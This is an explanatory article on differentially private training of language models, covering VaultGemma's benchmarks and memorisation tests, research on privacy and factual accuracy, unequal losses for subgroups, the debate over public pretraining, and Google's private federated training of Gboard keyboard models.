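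Training required a lot of computation. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, equivalent to roughly four passes over the data. Google ran it on 2,048 chips, each of which processed 64 rounds of four sequences before every update. The designers also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that they could use larger batches.

*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. ARC-E consists of easy school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The scores are percentages.

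| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B, ε ≤ 2 | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma is thus roughly as capable as a non-private model from about six years earlier. It has more factual knowledge than that model but is worse at predicting how a text continues. Some of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from using the older Gemma 2 training recipe rather than from privacy.

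To test for memorisation, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. None matched, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. At 95% confidence, the memorisation rate on this kind of test is therefore below about three in a million. All the non-private Gemma models showed some memorisation.

The formal guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the zero-out definition, and it covers one 1,024-token sequence, not a whole document or a person. The data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. By the general conversion for groups, seven copies of a one-sequence document have a guarantee of only ε = 14 and δ = 0.0009. Seven copies is the worst case, and most sources supplied fewer than three copies of a document, but longer documents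 span several sequences, which weakens their guarantee. A fact about one person that appears on hundreds of web pages has practically no formal protection. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was also trained without differential privacy.

### Learning facts under privacy

A private model can reach a good loss and still get facts wrong. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested this on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data contain nothing from after 2020. They fine-tuned it on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 231 science articles and 124 articles about AI that were new to it. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens.

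The fine-tuned model then wrote an article for each title. A second language model split the text into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. Ramesh and colleagues also ran this test on VaultGemma and several non-private models without fine-tuning. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
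| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| VaultGemma 1B, ε ≤ 2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private training increases hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. Their comparison is with non-private fine-tuning, and the first row suggests a milder reading. GPT-J was about as accurate after private fine-tuning as before, with no noticeable loss of knowledge from pretraining. The drawback was mainly that it learned few of the new facts. On the AI articles, fine-tuning gained 4.8 points without privacy, 0.9 at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. A user who expects a fine-tuned model to know the new material would still get confident errors.

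Human raters found a larger difference than the automatic test. Five computer science students judged claims from 30 of the AI articles. Among the articles with better automatic scores, they found that the source supported 54% of claims without privacy and 32% at ε = 16. The share they judged true fell less, from 51% to 43%. The raters and the automatic test agreed only weakly to moderately on whether a source supported a claim, so small differences in the table deserve caution.

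VaultGemma did clearly worse than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although its training data probably included them and GPT-2's could not have.

One likely cause is that private fine-tuning spreads the model's probability over more candidate words. On unfamiliar text it also changed their ranking, so a wrong name could become more probable than the right one. On text from GPT-J's pretraining data, the ranking and the factual accuracy stayed the same. Ramesh and colleagues also found that privately trained models often had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error closely related to the loss, but made fewer correct claims. Scaling laws that predict only the loss could therefore leave out some of the harm from private training.

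They also trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, over 15 passes. Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none.

These thresholds probably do not carry over to larger datasets. VaultGemma had an ε of at most 2, yet it answered more trivia questions correctly than the non-private GPT-2. Its σ of 0.61 was in the range that Ramesh and colleagues tested, but its huge batches made the noise in the average gradient tiny. At any scale, a model with a small ε should still be unable to reliably learn a fact from a single record, because the guarantee is designed to prevent that.

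### Who loses the most accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large drops in accuracy for small groups. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 records, ten of them from a minority with distinctive features, and the noise multiplier σ is 1. After each gradient is clipped to norm at most C, the minority's gradients add up to a vector of length at most 10C, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of C. The noise is at least a tenth of the minority's signal but can be as little as about a thousandth of the majority's.

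*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives bounds on the test loss of each class and subgroup in a small network. The bounds differ because groups differ in how strong their distinguishing features are, how much clipping shortens their gradients, and how many records they have. More noise-free computation would not remove the effect of having few records, because a small group supplies little signal in any batch that represents the population.

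It is less clear whether unequal accuracy losses are inevitable in practice. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) traces the debate to a 2019 finding that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than others, for example more for women than for men. Researchers replied in 2023 that tuning the settings specifically for private training can avoid this harm. Many comparisons had reused settings from non-private runs. But tuning on private data adds to the privacy loss, and the settings with the best average accuracy may still be poor for a small group.

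Methods designed to make classifiers fairer do not reliably prevent differential privacy from sharply reducing accuracy for some subgroups. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) combined several of these methods with differential privacy and measured the results for each subgroup. Privacy made membership inference attacks less successful in every subgroup, but test accuracy fell below 5% in some. The size of the loss varied with the dataset, the subgroup and the fairness method. In some applications overall performance held up well, so checking only the average could have hidden the failures.

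### The dispute over public pretraining

Most of these drawbacks shrink if the trainer first trains a model on public data without privacy, then uses DP-SGD to fine-tune it on the sensitive data. The pretrained model already recognises general patterns, so it has less to learn from the noisy steps. On ImageNet, where private training from scratch reaches about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, De and colleagues reached 83.8% at ε = 0.5 after public pretraining. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) raised the best result at ε = 8 to 88.5%. For language models, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) cites work that privately fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with only modest drops in performance.

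Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private. People post contact details for a particular purpose, and others upload sensitive material about them without their knowledge. Private fine-tuning does not protect this material, and if it leaks, the people affected can only be told that their data were not considered worth protecting. Even well-studied datasets have this problem. ImageNet contains images of children and nudity, and the creators of TinyImages, a collection of 80 million web images, withdrew it.

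This objection is about which data count as public and what a developer may claim. The mathematical guarantee for the fine-tuning data holds whatever the model saw before. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have given informed consent, but much of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from the size of uncurated web data. VaultGemma avoids the objection by protecting its pretraining data too, but is much less capable as a result.

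Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the measured gains would carry over to sensitive data. In a standard test, researchers pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, but every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet, so the private stage mainly teaches the model to recognise familiar objects at a lower resolution. Medical images are much less common on the web. Without fine-tuning, BASIC-L, a large model trained on web images, scored only 59.6% on PCam, a medical dataset where guessing would give about 50%. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may repair some of this weakness. The GPT-J results fit their concern, since private fine-tuning taught the model less about new AI products than about scientific topics that its pretraining data partly covered.

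To settle such questions, Mokhtari and colleagues propose testing on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They want researchers to report separate results for training without public data, with two standard public datasets, and with unrestricted pretraining. They also ask for the accuracy of pretrained models that use none of the private data, which amounts to ε = 0. Without this baseline, a private method could appear successful even if it were less accurate than a model that didn't use the sensitive images.

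The privacy unit is again a problem in the medical datasets. The X-ray collection contains 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. A per-image guarantee therefore protects a patient considerably less than a per-patient guarantee with the same ε.

The last objection is that the models which benefit most from public pretraining are too large to run on a phone, so people have to send their private text to a company's servers to use them. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this could be a net loss for privacy, even if the model reveals nothing about its training data.

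### Gboard: private training on data from phones

Google's Gboard keyboard suggests the next word and corrects typing errors using models small enough to run on the phone. Google trained them on what people type through federated learning, in which phones compute gradients on their own data and a server combines them. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that adding a pretraining stage improved both privacy and accuracy. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), more than 30 Gboard models had user-level guarantees by early 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

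The older system had little control over when a phone took part. Google Research's blog post *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (October 2, 2026) announced a replacement, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper with the same title. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it once. Only processors that isolate their memory and can prove which program they are running can obtain the decryption keys. Each upload is tied to a list of permitted programs, which Google publishes so that outsiders can check how the programs add noise.

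Because all the uploads are available before training starts, the program can schedule them evenly. One English model had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round. Going through all of them takes about 1,800 rounds, so no device took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the old system, the maximum was eight times, sometimes with only 561 rounds in between. The noise is correlated between rounds, so the privacy loss depends on both how many times a device takes part and how far apart those rounds are. For the same guarantee, the new schedule needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

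The new system also reaches more people. To train a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices over 38 days and favoured phones that were often available. The new system used all 17.8 million uploads it collected in about six days.

Daly and colleagues live-tested the new English model against the one already in use, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected stayed about the same. The privacy budget, measured by ρ in zero-concentrated differential privacy, fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Under the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

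The guarantee covers everything one device contributes, a much more meaningful unit than a sequence of text. It applies to the published model. The secrecy of the uploaded data depends instead on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure processors have known weaknesses. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the privacy accounting cannot include the extra privacy that random sampling would otherwise provide. Hiding this information would lower the provable privacy loss without changing the noise.

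So far the system has trained models with at most ten million parameters, a hundredth the size of VaultGemma. Much larger models would probably need secure graphics processors and faster communication between machines.
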